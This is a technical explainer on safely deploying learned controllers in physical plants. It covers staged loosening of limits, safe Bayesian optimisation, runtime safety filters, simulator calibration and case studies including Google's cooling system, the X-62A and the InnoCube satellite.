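Adding the errors assumes that they all reach their worst values together. If they were random and independent, an engineer could instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a margin of about 0.9 °C and a limit of 26.1 °C. That would be risky in the server hall because a heatwave can both take the model outside the conditions in its data and make the air warm faster, so large errors are likely to coincide.

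Suppose several months of data then show that the model is accurate to within 0.3 °C. The margin falls to 1.1 °C and the working limit rises to 25.9 °C. More operating data won't reduce the other two errors, but a better sensor would reduce the 0.3 °C sensor error, and more frequent decisions would reduce the 0.5 °C error.

For this step, the engineers need about 300 independent predictions, none wrong by more than 0.3 °C, to be 95% confident that larger errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases. The model makes 288 predictions a day for the hall, but consecutive predictions concern nearly the same conditions, so a day's record may amount to only a few independent tests. Even with enough data, the engineers can conclude only that the model's error rarely exceeds 0.3 °C, not that it never does.

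The new limit also allows temperatures that are rare in the data the engineers used to measure the model's error, because the controller was keeping the air below 25.5 °C at the time. They could move to 25.7 °C first, check the errors there and then continue to 25.9 °C.

### Evidence for going forward and going back

Each kind of loosening needs its own evidence. The table gives conditions that would be reasonable for the server hall.

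| Change | Evidence that should permit it | Events that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the working limit from 25.5 to 25.9 °C | Prediction errors stay within 0.3 °C across the loads and weather in which the new limit will apply | A larger prediction error, or a sensor that fails calibration |
| Raise the highest setpoint from 9 to 10 °C | Even a pessimistic forecast at 10 °C stays within the working limit | The air warms more than the pessimistic forecast |
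| Allow operation in summer | Simulated hot days, then supervised operation on the first warm days | Weather or load outside the range already tested |
| Stop continuous supervision | Operators seldom intervene, engineers can explain each intervention, and the return to the old rules works when they test it | An unexplained intervention, a failed return to the old rules, or a substantially different policy |

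A record without violations is weak evidence of safety when violations are rare. After thirty days without one, the true rate could still be nearly one day in ten, at 95% confidence. Engineers learn more from how close the air came to the limit and how far off the predictions were, because they can measure both every day.

The software should be able to restore the previous, tighter limit at once, but an engineer should have to investigate before loosening it again. Retraining complicates staged loosening because evidence about one policy doesn't fully apply to its replacement. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day in the chiller trials, so they needed tests they could repeat on each new model.

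### Expanding a set of safe settings

Some algorithms set how far to loosen the limits at each step. The best known is SafeOpt, which *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* introduced in 2015. It searches for the best value of a setting, starting from at least one value that engineers already know is safe and trying only values that it can show to be safe.

Let $a$ be the setting and $g(a)$ the room left before the limit. In the server hall, $a$ could be the chilled-water setpoint for a one-day trial, and $g(a)$ would be 27 °C minus the hottest inlet temperature that day. SafeOpt models $g$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$ for every setting, including untried ones. The standard deviation is small near settings the algorithm has tried and grows further away. The pessimistic estimate is

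$$\ell(a) = \mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a)$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. To extend the safe set, the algorithm also uses a bound $L$ on how quickly $g$ can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. If a setting $a$ is already in the safe set, a new setting $a'$ may join it when

$$\ell(a) - L\,|a - a'| \ge 0$$

Suppose the hall's known safe setpoint is 8 °C, where the pessimistic estimate of the hottest air is 25.4 °C, 1.6 °C below the limit. If each extra degree of setpoint warms the air by at most 0.8 °C, every setpoint up to 10 °C is safe. A trial at 10 °C gives a pessimistic estimate of 26.2 °C, which leaves a margin of 0.8 °C and extends the safe set to 11 °C. A trial at 11 °C gives 26.8 °C and extends it only to 11.25 °C. The steps shrink automatically as the estimate approaches the limit.

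To choose which safe setting to try next, the algorithm considers those that might be the best so far and those that might enlarge the safe set, then picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain. At first, this is usually a setting near the edge of the safe set.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several constraints at once and tested it on a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. In one experiment, the algorithm tuned two controller settings over 30 trials, and the drone had to move one metre in each trial. Some of the possible settings would certainly have made it crash. The algorithm started from a stable but sluggish controller and ended with a fast and smooth one. It never tried a setting that fell below the safety threshold, which in this experiment was a minimum level of performance.

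They also proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The starting settings really are safe.
- The measurement noise is no larger than the engineers assumed.
- The unknown function is regular enough for the chosen Gaussian process, and engineers know a number $B$ that bounds its size and roughness.
- For the version that uses $L$, the bound on the rate of change is correct.

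The bound $B$ enters directly into the degree of caution:

$$\beta = B + 4\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ describes the measurement noise, and $\gamma$ measures how much the trials so far could have revealed about the function. If the true function is rougher than $B$ allows, $\beta$ is too small and the algorithm may classify unsafe settings as safe.

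The proof also doesn't guarantee the best possible performance, only that SafeOpt will find nearly the best setting it can reach through safe ones. If setpoints from 12 to 13 °C are unsafe but 14 °C would be safe with a different pump arrangement, SafeOpt will never reach 14 °C.

On the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 and did not use $L$, because they considered the theoretical value too cautious for experiments. They note that a constant $\beta$ roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole series. Even if the model is right, thirty independent trials exactly on the edge of the safe set would have about a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe setting, although in practice many trials are well inside the edge.

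Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that this shortcut is nearly universal and that it removes the guarantee. Their numerical experiments showed that the usual constants can lead to significant errors in the bounds even on fairly simple problems. A valid formula for $\beta$ kept the algorithm safe when $B$ was right, but an incorrect $B$ caused significant safety violations, and they know of no way to derive $B$ from ordinary engineering knowledge.

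Their alternative uses only $L$ and a maximum measurement error $E$ to determine which settings are safe. If a trial at setting $a$ gives the measurement $y$, a new setting $a'$ is safe when $y - E - L|a-a'| \ge 0$. The Gaussian process is then used only to find promising settings. In the server hall, a reading of 25.1 °C with a maximum error of 0.3 °C would give the same 25.4 °C as before. An engineer can estimate $L$ from the physics of the plant or a detailed simulation, and can discuss it with colleagues in degrees of air temperature per degree of setpoint. The tests used artificial functions, so they don't show how well engineers choose $L$ in practice.

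*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as $B$. It instead estimates $B$ from the data, deliberately on the high side, and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. $L$ seems the better choice for a cooling plant because engineers can check it against a heat balance, but that advantage mostly disappears for a plant they understand less well.

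Changing conditions are a problem for all these methods, because a setpoint that is safe in April may be unsafe in July. To handle this, Berkenkamp and colleagues add outside conditions, which they call contexts, to the Gaussian process. A trial at 20 °C outdoors then helps predict results at 22 °C but is of little use at 35 °C. The guarantee requires at least one known safe setting in every context. If there is none, the algorithm has to stop and request input from an expert. In the server hall, the software could return control to the old rules in that case.

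SafeOpt works best with a few parameters, so it can't tune the hundreds of thousands of weights in a neural network. It is more useful for tuning the limits around the network, such as the highest setpoint the policy may choose. The policy must stay fixed during those trials, because changing it would also change the function that SafeOpt estimates.

### Transferring authority gradually

Expanding the safe set widens what a controller may do. Another approach allows the full range from the beginning and mixes the learned controller's action with that of a cautious one. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, calculate the action as

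$$a = w(s)\,a_{\text{cautious}} + (1 - w(s))\,a_{\text{learned}}$$

The cautious action comes from model predictive control. The weight $w(s)$ depends on the state and starts close to 1 in every state, so the applied action is initially close to the cautious one. If the cautious controller proposes a setpoint of 8 °C and the learned controller proposes 11 °C, a weight of 0.9 gives 8.3 °C. Once the weight falls to 0.3, the same proposals give 10.1 °C.

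A small network sets the weight given to the learned and cautious controllers, and training adjusts that weight towards the mixture with the highest estimated long-term reward. States that the plant visits often have more influence on training, so the learned controller's weight usually increases there first. It might have most of the weight on a mild weekday, while the cautious controller still has most of it during a heatwave.

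Tian and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: two models of blood-glucose control, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. They counted how many of the first 100 training runs ended with the system outside its limits. Their method had no failures on any task. A standard learning algorithm without protection averaged between 19 and 99 failures, depending on the task. The cautious controller alone had no failures either, but it didn't improve with experience, and their method eventually outperformed it.

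The protection depends on the accuracy of the cautious controller's model. When Tian and colleagues simulated patients who differed greatly from the model, with two important parameters at three-eighths or less of their expected values, the combined controller began to fail. They traced all these failures to the cautious controller, whose model was misleading.

The method also has no separate test for whether the learned controller should get more authority. The weight follows estimated reward, and the estimate can be wrong. Mixing can also turn two safe actions into an unsafe one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged action steers straight into it. A filter after the mixing step could catch this.

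### Tightening limits while the plant is running

Stages normally last for weeks or months, but conditions can change within minutes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, recalculates the limit at every step. The method starts with a budget $B$ for the total safety cost of a run, a different quantity from the $B$ in SafeOpt. If the run has used $C_t$ by step $t$ and lasts $T$ steps, the largest cost allowed in the next step is roughly

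$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\times g_t$$

The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The filter replaces any action whose estimated cost is above $\tau_t$.

In the server hall, the cost of each step could be the number of degrees by which the air exceeds 26 °C. A daily budget of 28.8 then allows an average of 0.1 °C per step. If the controller has used 20 by midday, only 8.8 remains for the last 144 steps, and the allowance falls to about 0.06 °C per step. A rapid change in load with $g_t = 0.5$ would halve that allowance.

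The formula can also loosen the limit. If the hall has used none of its budget by ten in the evening, all 28.8 of it remains for the last 24 steps. The allowance is then 1.2 °C, which would let the air reach 27.2 °C. A plant with a hard limit therefore needs a fixed cap as well.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on four simulated driving tasks with varying amounts of traffic. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% for the policy alone to 0.7% for the same policy with the adaptive filter. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from adapting the limit and how much from filtering in general. The method also assumes that a sufficiently safe alternative action always exists, which may not be true once the plant is in a dangerous state.

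### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known full-scale case of giving a learned controller authority in stages is Google's system for cooling its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the company began in 2016 with a system that only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that following the recommendations took too much effort. They asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

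By August 2018 the learned controller was running the cooling in several data centres directly, under the operators' supervision. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of possible actions. It discarded low-confidence actions, checked the rest against the operators' list of constraints and sent its choice to the site. The site's own control system then checked that action against a separate list. Operators could take back control at any time, and a violation automatically returned the system to a neutral state.

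Google gave the system more authority, but Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately restricted it to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Energy savings per unit of cooling rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later, compared with the period before the system took over. Over roughly the same time, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the additional data and describe the wider limits as a future step, so their figures don't show what widening the limits would achieve.

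The figures don't isolate the effect of the data either. The comparison is with earlier periods, so changes in equipment or operating practice could have contributed. The published graph also shows a trailing twelve-month average, which may have risen partly because older months dropped out. Luo and colleagues made a stronger comparison in their commercial trials by alternating daily between controllers, although those trials took place in other buildings.

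It is also unclear whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count it without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control, although the survey also describes the commercial trials as building on earlier reinforcement learning at Google. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict the results of actions and a search for the best action, but they don't use the term "reinforcement learning". The distinction matters less for staging than for claims about what reinforcement learning has achieved in industry, because a controller that relies on learned predictions needs the same care with its limits.

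### Flight tests of the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that software can fly it. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force, teams loaded policies trained by machine learning into the aircraft and eventually flew it against a human-piloted fighter. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how they tested each policy first in simulation, then in simulation with the real flight hardware, and only then in the air.

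In the air, the teams widened the operating conditions by moving to more dangerous manoeuvres. The Washington Times (2024) dates the first flight under AI control to December 2022 and the first against a crewed F-16 to September 2023. The programme began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The programme made 21 test flights.

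The software's authority changed much less. Safety pilots stayed on board with a switch to turn the software off, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over. The teams also tested whether the policies stayed within the aircraft's flight limits, avoided collisions and followed the rules of combat training, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Even so, the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School told Breaking Defense (2024) that as of April 2024 there was still no route to certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning.

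Teams retrained the policies daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme. A safe flight was therefore only partial evidence that the next day's software was safe. The parts of the system that didn't change, mainly the pilots and their switch, had to provide much of the protection.

Later tests on the same aircraft focused on the protection itself. In September 2024, a team flew a filter based on control barrier functions, which blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft approached a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because a human was flying, the result supports the filter but provides little evidence about learned controllers. Still, it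 is sensible to test a filter against a human who is trying to defeat it before relying on it to restrain a learned controller.

A driverless taxi company can widen its operating conditions in stages, starting on dry suburban streets and then adding night driving, rain and faster roads. It can separately give the controller more authority by removing the safety driver, but only in districts where the driver no longer needs to intervene. A good record on quiet streets is weak evidence that the car will drive safely in a wet city centre, so the company would need a new period of supervised driving for each important addition.

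### Relaxing limits during training

The opposite approach gives the policy more freedom during training than it will have in service. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that strict limits during training restrict exploration and often lead to worse policies. They see little reason to enforce the final limits from the start when the policy is trained in a simulator or a supervised laboratory.

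Shperberg and colleagues begin with a high limit on cost and lower it until it equals the limit for deployment. The software can lower it on the same fixed schedule in every run, or wait until the policy has settled at one limit before imposing the next. They tested both methods on a simulated wheeled robot that had to press a button without touching hazards. The limit was relaxed for the first 95% of 10 million steps, and the full limit applied to the rest. Relaxed training produced policies with higher returns than strict training and similar costs, and waiting for the policy to settle worked better than any fixed schedule. However, the limit was on average cost, and they warn that a fixed schedule can end with a policy that still breaks it.

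This conflicts less with staged deployment than it seems to, because the relaxed phase happens in simulation, where violations do no damage. But the simulator may be wrong, which becomes a problem when the policy moves to the plant. In simulations that give some evidence on this, Tian and colleagues trained three learning algorithms in an imperfect model, then let them continue learning on the simulated plant. The algorithms failed less often than without the earlier training, but they still failed, except for one of them on the simpler glucose task.

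Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, gradually transfer control from a guide policy to a student policy. They first train the guide to explore widely in a controlled setting, where it may break the safety limits. The guide then protects the student as it learns the real task. Training pushes the student to imitate the guide while the student is unsafe, and this influence fades as the student becomes safer. In simulated tests, this prevented nearly all violations on the student's task. The method assumes that any policy that is safe in the controlled setting is also safe on the real task, which the sim-to-real gap puts in doubt.

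The objection about exploration still applies to a controller that keeps learning on the plant. If the hall's setpoint never goes above 9 °C, the data contain no direct evidence about 12 °C, and months of operation may add little to what engineers knew after the first week. Luo and colleagues had this problem because the old rules took repetitive actions. A very tight first limit can therefore delay the evidence that would justify loosening it. Operators can address this by deliberately varying the settings within the current limit and collecting more data near its edge, as SafeOpt does. This uses some extra energy, which an operator who wants to loosen the limits should plan for.

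### Comparing staged and immediate release

Google's cooling system and the X-62A flights were each a single programme that proceeded in stages. Neither was compared with a similar programme that skipped the stages, so these cases don't show how many failures the staging prevented, or how much it delayed the programmes and reduced their savings.

In a smaller, controlled comparison, Tian and colleagues tested two methods that start from the cautious controller. One transfers control gradually, using a weight that at first favors the cautious controller almost entirely. The other adds the learned controller's correction directly, without that weight. The direct method averaged about 4 to 8 failures in the first 100 training runs, while the gradual method had none. The methods also differ in other ways, and all the tests were in simulation, but the result supports giving the learned controller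 little authority at first.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a second, nonlinear controller on the physical quadrotor with and without the safety constraint. With the constraint, the algorithm expanded the safe region until it could go no further without risking a violation. Without it, the algorithm explored a larger region and eventually tried an unsafe setting. The test used one small drone with two adjustable settings, and it compared ways of searching for settings rather than ways of deciding when to release a finished policy.

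## Building and validating the simulator

Engineers can tolerate some errors in a simulator if they use it only for training, because they will test the finished policy elsewhere. If they also cite simulated runs as evidence that the policy is safe, the simulator must accurately model everything that could push the plant past a limit.

### What the simulator has to reproduce

The simulator of the server hall must first model the plant's dynamics, meaning how quickly the air warms or cools for a given server load, water setpoint and fan speed. Delays matter just as much. If the simulated second chiller delivers cold water at once and the real one takes 15 minutes, a policy can learn to start it at the last moment, which always works in simulation but is too late in the real hall.

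The simulator should give the policy a sensor reading with realistic noise, drift and dropouts, but check the 27 °C limit against the true air temperature. If the policy and the limit check use the same number, the simulation will miss violations caused by a sensor that reads one degree low.

The simulator must also include the software between the policy and the equipment. This includes the PID loops and sometimes the chiller's own program, which may prevent the chiller from restarting for some time after a stop. Lademann and colleagues point out that manufacturers often don't release the details of this local control logic, so engineers have to infer it from recordings.

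Engineers can take disturbances such as weather and jumps in load from historical records, but these may miss rare events. The data published with *Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, a study of a factory heating network, cover August 2024 to December 2025 at one-minute resolution. A record of that length for the server hall would include only one complete summer. Engineers would have to add a once-a-decade heatwave or a failed pump by hand.

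More detail makes a simulator slower, and training needs many simulated steps. On the same heating network, the engineers let the learned controller act only every three minutes, partly to keep the simulation fast. They did not analyse whether three minutes was short enough to capture all the relevant plant behaviour.

### Calibration and validation

Calibration means choosing the simulator's unknown parameters so that its output matches measurements from the plant. The usual method minimises the squared error:

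$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert y_i - \hat{y}(x_i, \theta) \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is a measurement, $x_i$ the conditions and commands at that moment, $\hat{y}$ the simulator's prediction and $\theta$ the list of parameters, such as a chiller's efficiency.

A simulator can fit its data well even when the data don't determine every parameter. Suppose the hall's old rules kept the air temperature almost constant for months. Cooling then always matched the heat from the servers, so the record contains little information about the hall's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. Values of 60 and 120 megajoules per degree would fit equally well. But if a chiller fails and 200 kW of heat is no longer removed, the air warms by 1 °C in five minutes with the first value and by 0.5 °C with the second. To find out which is right, engineers have to disturb the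 plant deliberately, for example by raising the setpoint by a degree and recording how the temperature responds.

Validation compares the calibrated simulator with measurements that were not used to calibrate it. Whole weeks of measurements make good test data, especially weeks with unusual weather or load. Randomly setting aside a fifth of the five-minute records would be a weak test, because each one would be nearly identical to records used for calibration. If engineers adjust the model after seeing the result, they need fresh data for the next check.

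Engineers should also test the simulator by giving it the starting state and the recorded commands, load and weather, then letting it simulate a day without correction. An error of 0.05 °C per step can grow to 0.6 °C within an hour if it always has the same sign. For a safety claim, the largest errors near the limit matter more than the average error.

### How far model error can move the cost

Tangri and Calliess use a standard bound on the difference that model error can make to a policy's expected discounted cost:

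$$\left|J_C(\pi) - \tilde{J}_C(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma_c}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma_c\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma_c}\right)$$

- $J_C(\pi)$ is the policy's cost on the plant and $\tilde{J}_C(\pi)$ its cost in the simulator.
- $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost in one step.
- $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs.
- $\varepsilon_0$ is the distance between the real and simulated distributions of starting states.
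- $\varepsilon_T$ is the distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator.

Both distances are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

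Suppose a step above 27 °C costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the starting states match exactly and $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.001. The total discounted cost lies between 0 and 100, and the bound is

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\left(0 + \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.01}\right) = 9.9$$

An error of one part in a thousand per step could therefore change the result by almost a tenth of the scale. If the cost limit were 5, even a simulated cost of zero would not guarantee that the real hall stayed within the limit.

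The number comes from a pessimistic calculation in which the plant and the simulator run side by side, with a 0.001 chance of diverging at each step. After they diverge, one is assumed to have no further cost and the other to have the maximum cost at every step. The chance that they have diverged by step $t$ is at most $0.001t$, and summing $0.99^t \times 0.001t$ over all steps gives 9.9.

Simulator errors usually matter less in real plants than this suggests. If the hall gets slightly warmer than the simulator predicted, the policy responds by adding cooling, so the real and simulated runs tend to converge again. Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two values are. If the simulator predicts exactly 25.00 °C and the air is exactly 25.01 °C, the distance is 1, its maximum, although no server would be affected. This also makes $\varepsilon_T$ very hard to estimate from plant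 data.

The bound still helps explain what causes the gap. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 makes the horizon about ten times longer, and the same $\varepsilon_T$ then gives a bound of 999 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A simulator accurate enough to support a claim about the next hour may therefore be useless for a claim about the next week.

The average in $\varepsilon_T$ also depends on the policy, so engineers can't validate the simulator once and trust it for every later policy. As a precaution, they can train the policy to a stricter cost limit than the real one. Tangri and Calliess show that the gap between the two limits has to exceed the model-error bound before simulation alone can guarantee that the policy meets the real limit.

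### The ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt

Lademann and colleagues give an unusually complete account of a calibrated simulator, a learned policy and a trial on the plant, which is the heating network of the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory gets its hot water from a boiler, a controllable storage tank and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. The target water temperature is 70 °C during production and 55 °C otherwise. A second tank buffers differences between supply and demand.

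The engineers built the simulator from physical models of the components and included the supervisory and local control logic. After they calibrated it, the simulated energy totals over two days differed from the measured totals by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

Energy totals are a lenient test, even when the figures look as respectable as these. A simulator whose estimates are too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon can still get the daily total right, and a correct total doesn't show that the water was hot enough at any given moment. Several calibrated parameters also ended up at the edges of their permitted ranges. This usually means that the best fit lies outside the range, often because the parameter is compensating for something missing from the model. Lademann and colleagues take these edge values as a sign of unresolved model errors or faulty measurements.

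The learned controller chose one of three settings for each of four components, which gives 81 combinations. A heat-producing unit could be off or set to one of two fixed temperatures, and the storage tank could charge, idle or discharge. Software blocked any choice that would have stopped a heat-and-power unit within three hours of starting it. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, or 40 to 85 °C otherwise, the old rules took over until it returned to that range.

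| | Old rules, simulated (90 days) | Learned controller, simulated (90 days) | Old rules, plant (3 days) | Learned controller, plant (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Runtime measure of wear (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
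| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The learned controller cut operating costs by 18% in simulation, but on the plant it cost about 4% more than the old rules. Its total reward on the plant, which combines money, temperature errors and wear, was −297, compared with −95 for the old rules. However, the simulator was too pessimistic about wear, predicting far more than the plant trial showed.

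The simulator predicted the temperature shortfall correctly for the old rules but not for the learned controller, as expected when model error depends on the policy. The learned controller ran the plant very differently from the old rules, keeping the storage tank permanently active, switching frequently between charging and discharging, and never using the second heat-and-power unit. Lademann and colleagues don't trace the temperature gap to a single cause, but the storage tank is a plausible one because the sensors can't measure its heat content accurately.

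The trial was short, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap's direction is a clear reason not to approve a policy on simulated results alone. The underlying study also tested model predictive control and a market-based controller, in which software agents bid for heat, both in simulation and on the plant.

### Training across many simulators

If engineers can't determine a parameter, they can train the policy on many values of it, a method called domain randomisation. In the server hall, each training run might draw a heat capacity between 60 and 120 megajoules per degree, a chiller start-up time between 10 and 20 minutes, and a sensor error between −0.5 and 0.5 °C. A policy that does well across these simulated halls can't depend on one exact value of any parameter.

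The usual version requires only that the average cost over the simulated halls stays below the limit. If a policy has a cost of 1 in each of four simulated halls and 16 in a fifth, the average is 4, which meets a limit of 5, but the real hall may resemble the fifth.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty for situations in which the randomised simulators disagree. At each training step, several simulators start from the same state and apply the same action, and the software measures how much their predictions vary. The training algorithm then uses the penalised cost

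$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j})$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the value that simulator $i$ predicts for part $j$ of the next state, $n$ is the number of simulators and $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism.

For example, four simulated halls might predict 25.9, 26.0, 26.0 and 26.1 °C after one action, and 25.6, 25.9, 26.2 and 26.7 °C after another. The variances are about 0.007 and 0.22. With $\lambda = 2$, the first action adds 0.013 to the cost and the second adds 0.44, nearly half as much as an actual violation. The policy learns to avoid the second action unless that action greatly reduces other parts of the cost.

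The theory behind the penalty uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two predictions are, so an error of 0.01 °C counts for little. As and colleagues prove that

$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; \tilde{J}_C(\pi) + \frac{\gamma_c L_C}{1-\gamma_c}\,\bar{D}$$

where $\tilde{J}_C$ is now the average cost over the randomised simulators, $\bar{D}$ is the average distance between their predictions and the real plant's response, and $L_C$ limits how much a small change in the state can change the future cost. If an extra degree adds at most 2 to the future cost and the predictions are off by 0.01 °C, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the real cost can exceed the simulated one by at most about 2. The total variation bound would allow the full 100.

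Computing $\bar{D}$ requires data from the plant, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among the simulators as a substitute. The safety proof holds if the penalty is large enough to cover the true error, which depends on the choice of $\lambda$ and on the real plant being similar enough to the simulated ones. If every simulator omits the chiller's starting delay, their disagreement will not reflect the resulting error, and the penalty may be too small.

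As and colleagues trained policies for a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, entirely in simulation, then ran each car policy five times and each robot policy ten times on the real machines. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines. Policies trained with SPiDR met it on both. They also performed better on the car, because they drove more slowly and no longer overshot the target. On the robot, they completed every trial without a fall, while an existing robust training method with its default settings followed commands in only about 12% of trials.

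In six further tasks, the researchers trained in one simulator and tested in another. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six, while ordinary domain randomisation met it in none. In a simulated racing task, the training simulator lacked some of the physics in the test simulator, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. This is only one task, but the result is encouraging because disagreement between simulators could fail as a warning when physics is missing from training. In a separate test on three walking and running tasks, calculating disagreement from eight simulators was enough to keep the policy within its limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

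These limits apply to expected discounted cost, so meeting them doesn't show that every step was safe. Tangri and Calliess later tested SPiDR on three of their own simulated tasks. It stayed safe on all three but earned less reward than their method, and they had to tune its penalty separately for each task. Tuning $\lambda$ on the system where the policy will run requires the trials that simulation was meant to avoid.

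### A satellite controller trained on the ground

A more successful transfer took place in orbit. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first learned controller to turn a satellite to a chosen orientation in space. InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite developed by universities in Würzburg and Berlin, carries three motor-driven flywheels called reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way. Once a second, a small neural network takes the satellite's orientation and rotation as input and sets how hard to drive each wheel.

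The team placed a duplicate of the satellite's electronics in a cooled vacuum chamber and recorded the sensors as it warmed up. They used data from five such experiments to set the simulated noise, then increased that noise by 20%. A design model and flight data agreed to within 2.5% on the satellite's moments of inertia, which describe how hard it is to turn, but the team varied them by 15% in each direction during training. They also allowed for an error of up to 25% in cancelling the satellite's own magnetism. That range proved wide enough when they later had to operate without one of the two sets of magnetic coils.

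The wheels still behaved in ways the simulator didn't include. Each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. At low speeds, the wheels sometimes stopped responding, and the measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The team left these faults out of the simulator because they wanted to know whether the policy could handle them without further training.

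In the main test, the controller had to bring all three axes within 1° of the target and hold them there for at least 15 seconds. It repeated the same turn in one series of seven manoeuvres and turned from a range of orientations in another series of six. It met the criterion all 13 times. The satellite's existing controller met it five times in the same two series, but its designers had tuned it for a much looser requirement, so the comparison isn't fair, and Djebko and colleagues present it only as a reference.

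The simulator predicted the controller's final accuracy well but underestimated how long it would take to settle. Settling took 66 seconds on average in the repeated series, compared with 34 in simulation, and 87 seconds in the varied series, compared with 50. The extra time was acceptable for the satellite, but it might not be in a server hall, where a policy that takes twice as long as predicted to restore the right temperature could break the temperature limit in the meantime.

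The test also measured orientation by adding up readings from the satellite's own gyroscopes, without an outside reference. It therefore shows that the satellite reached the intended orientation according to its gyroscopes, but not how accurately it pointed in space. A failure would also have had limited consequences, because InnoCube generates enough power even while tumbling, and separate software would have shut the controller down if the satellite had turned faster than 20° per second, which never happened.

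The contrast with Darmstadt is probably due largely to differences between the plants. A rigid satellite follows well-known equations with a few parameters, so the team could choose ranges that covered most of the uncertainty. A heating network has layered tanks, proprietary control software and changing demand, which make it much harder to list everything the simulator should vary.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a policy that moved from simulation to a real house without further training. The sun made some rooms too warm even when their heating valves were fully closed. A heating policy cannot remove heat once it is in the room, but a simulator with realistic sunshine can show when the controller is unable to meet a temperature limit.

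### Digital twins

A simulator that matched the plant in spring may be wrong by autumn because of dirt, wear or new equipment. A digital twin is a simulator that software keeps correcting with live measurements. The software updates the twin's estimate of the plant's current state. If the twin predicts 25.4 °C and the sensor reads 25.8 °C, for example, a filter that gives the sensor a weight of one quarter sets the estimate to 25.5 °C. The software also repeats the calibration, so that the twin's chiller becomes less efficient as the real one does.

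*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* puts a digital twin between the control policies and a data centre. Several policies propose actions, and the twin simulates each one. The software corrects any action that would break a limit, then picks the best. An operator can approve, change or reject the choice.

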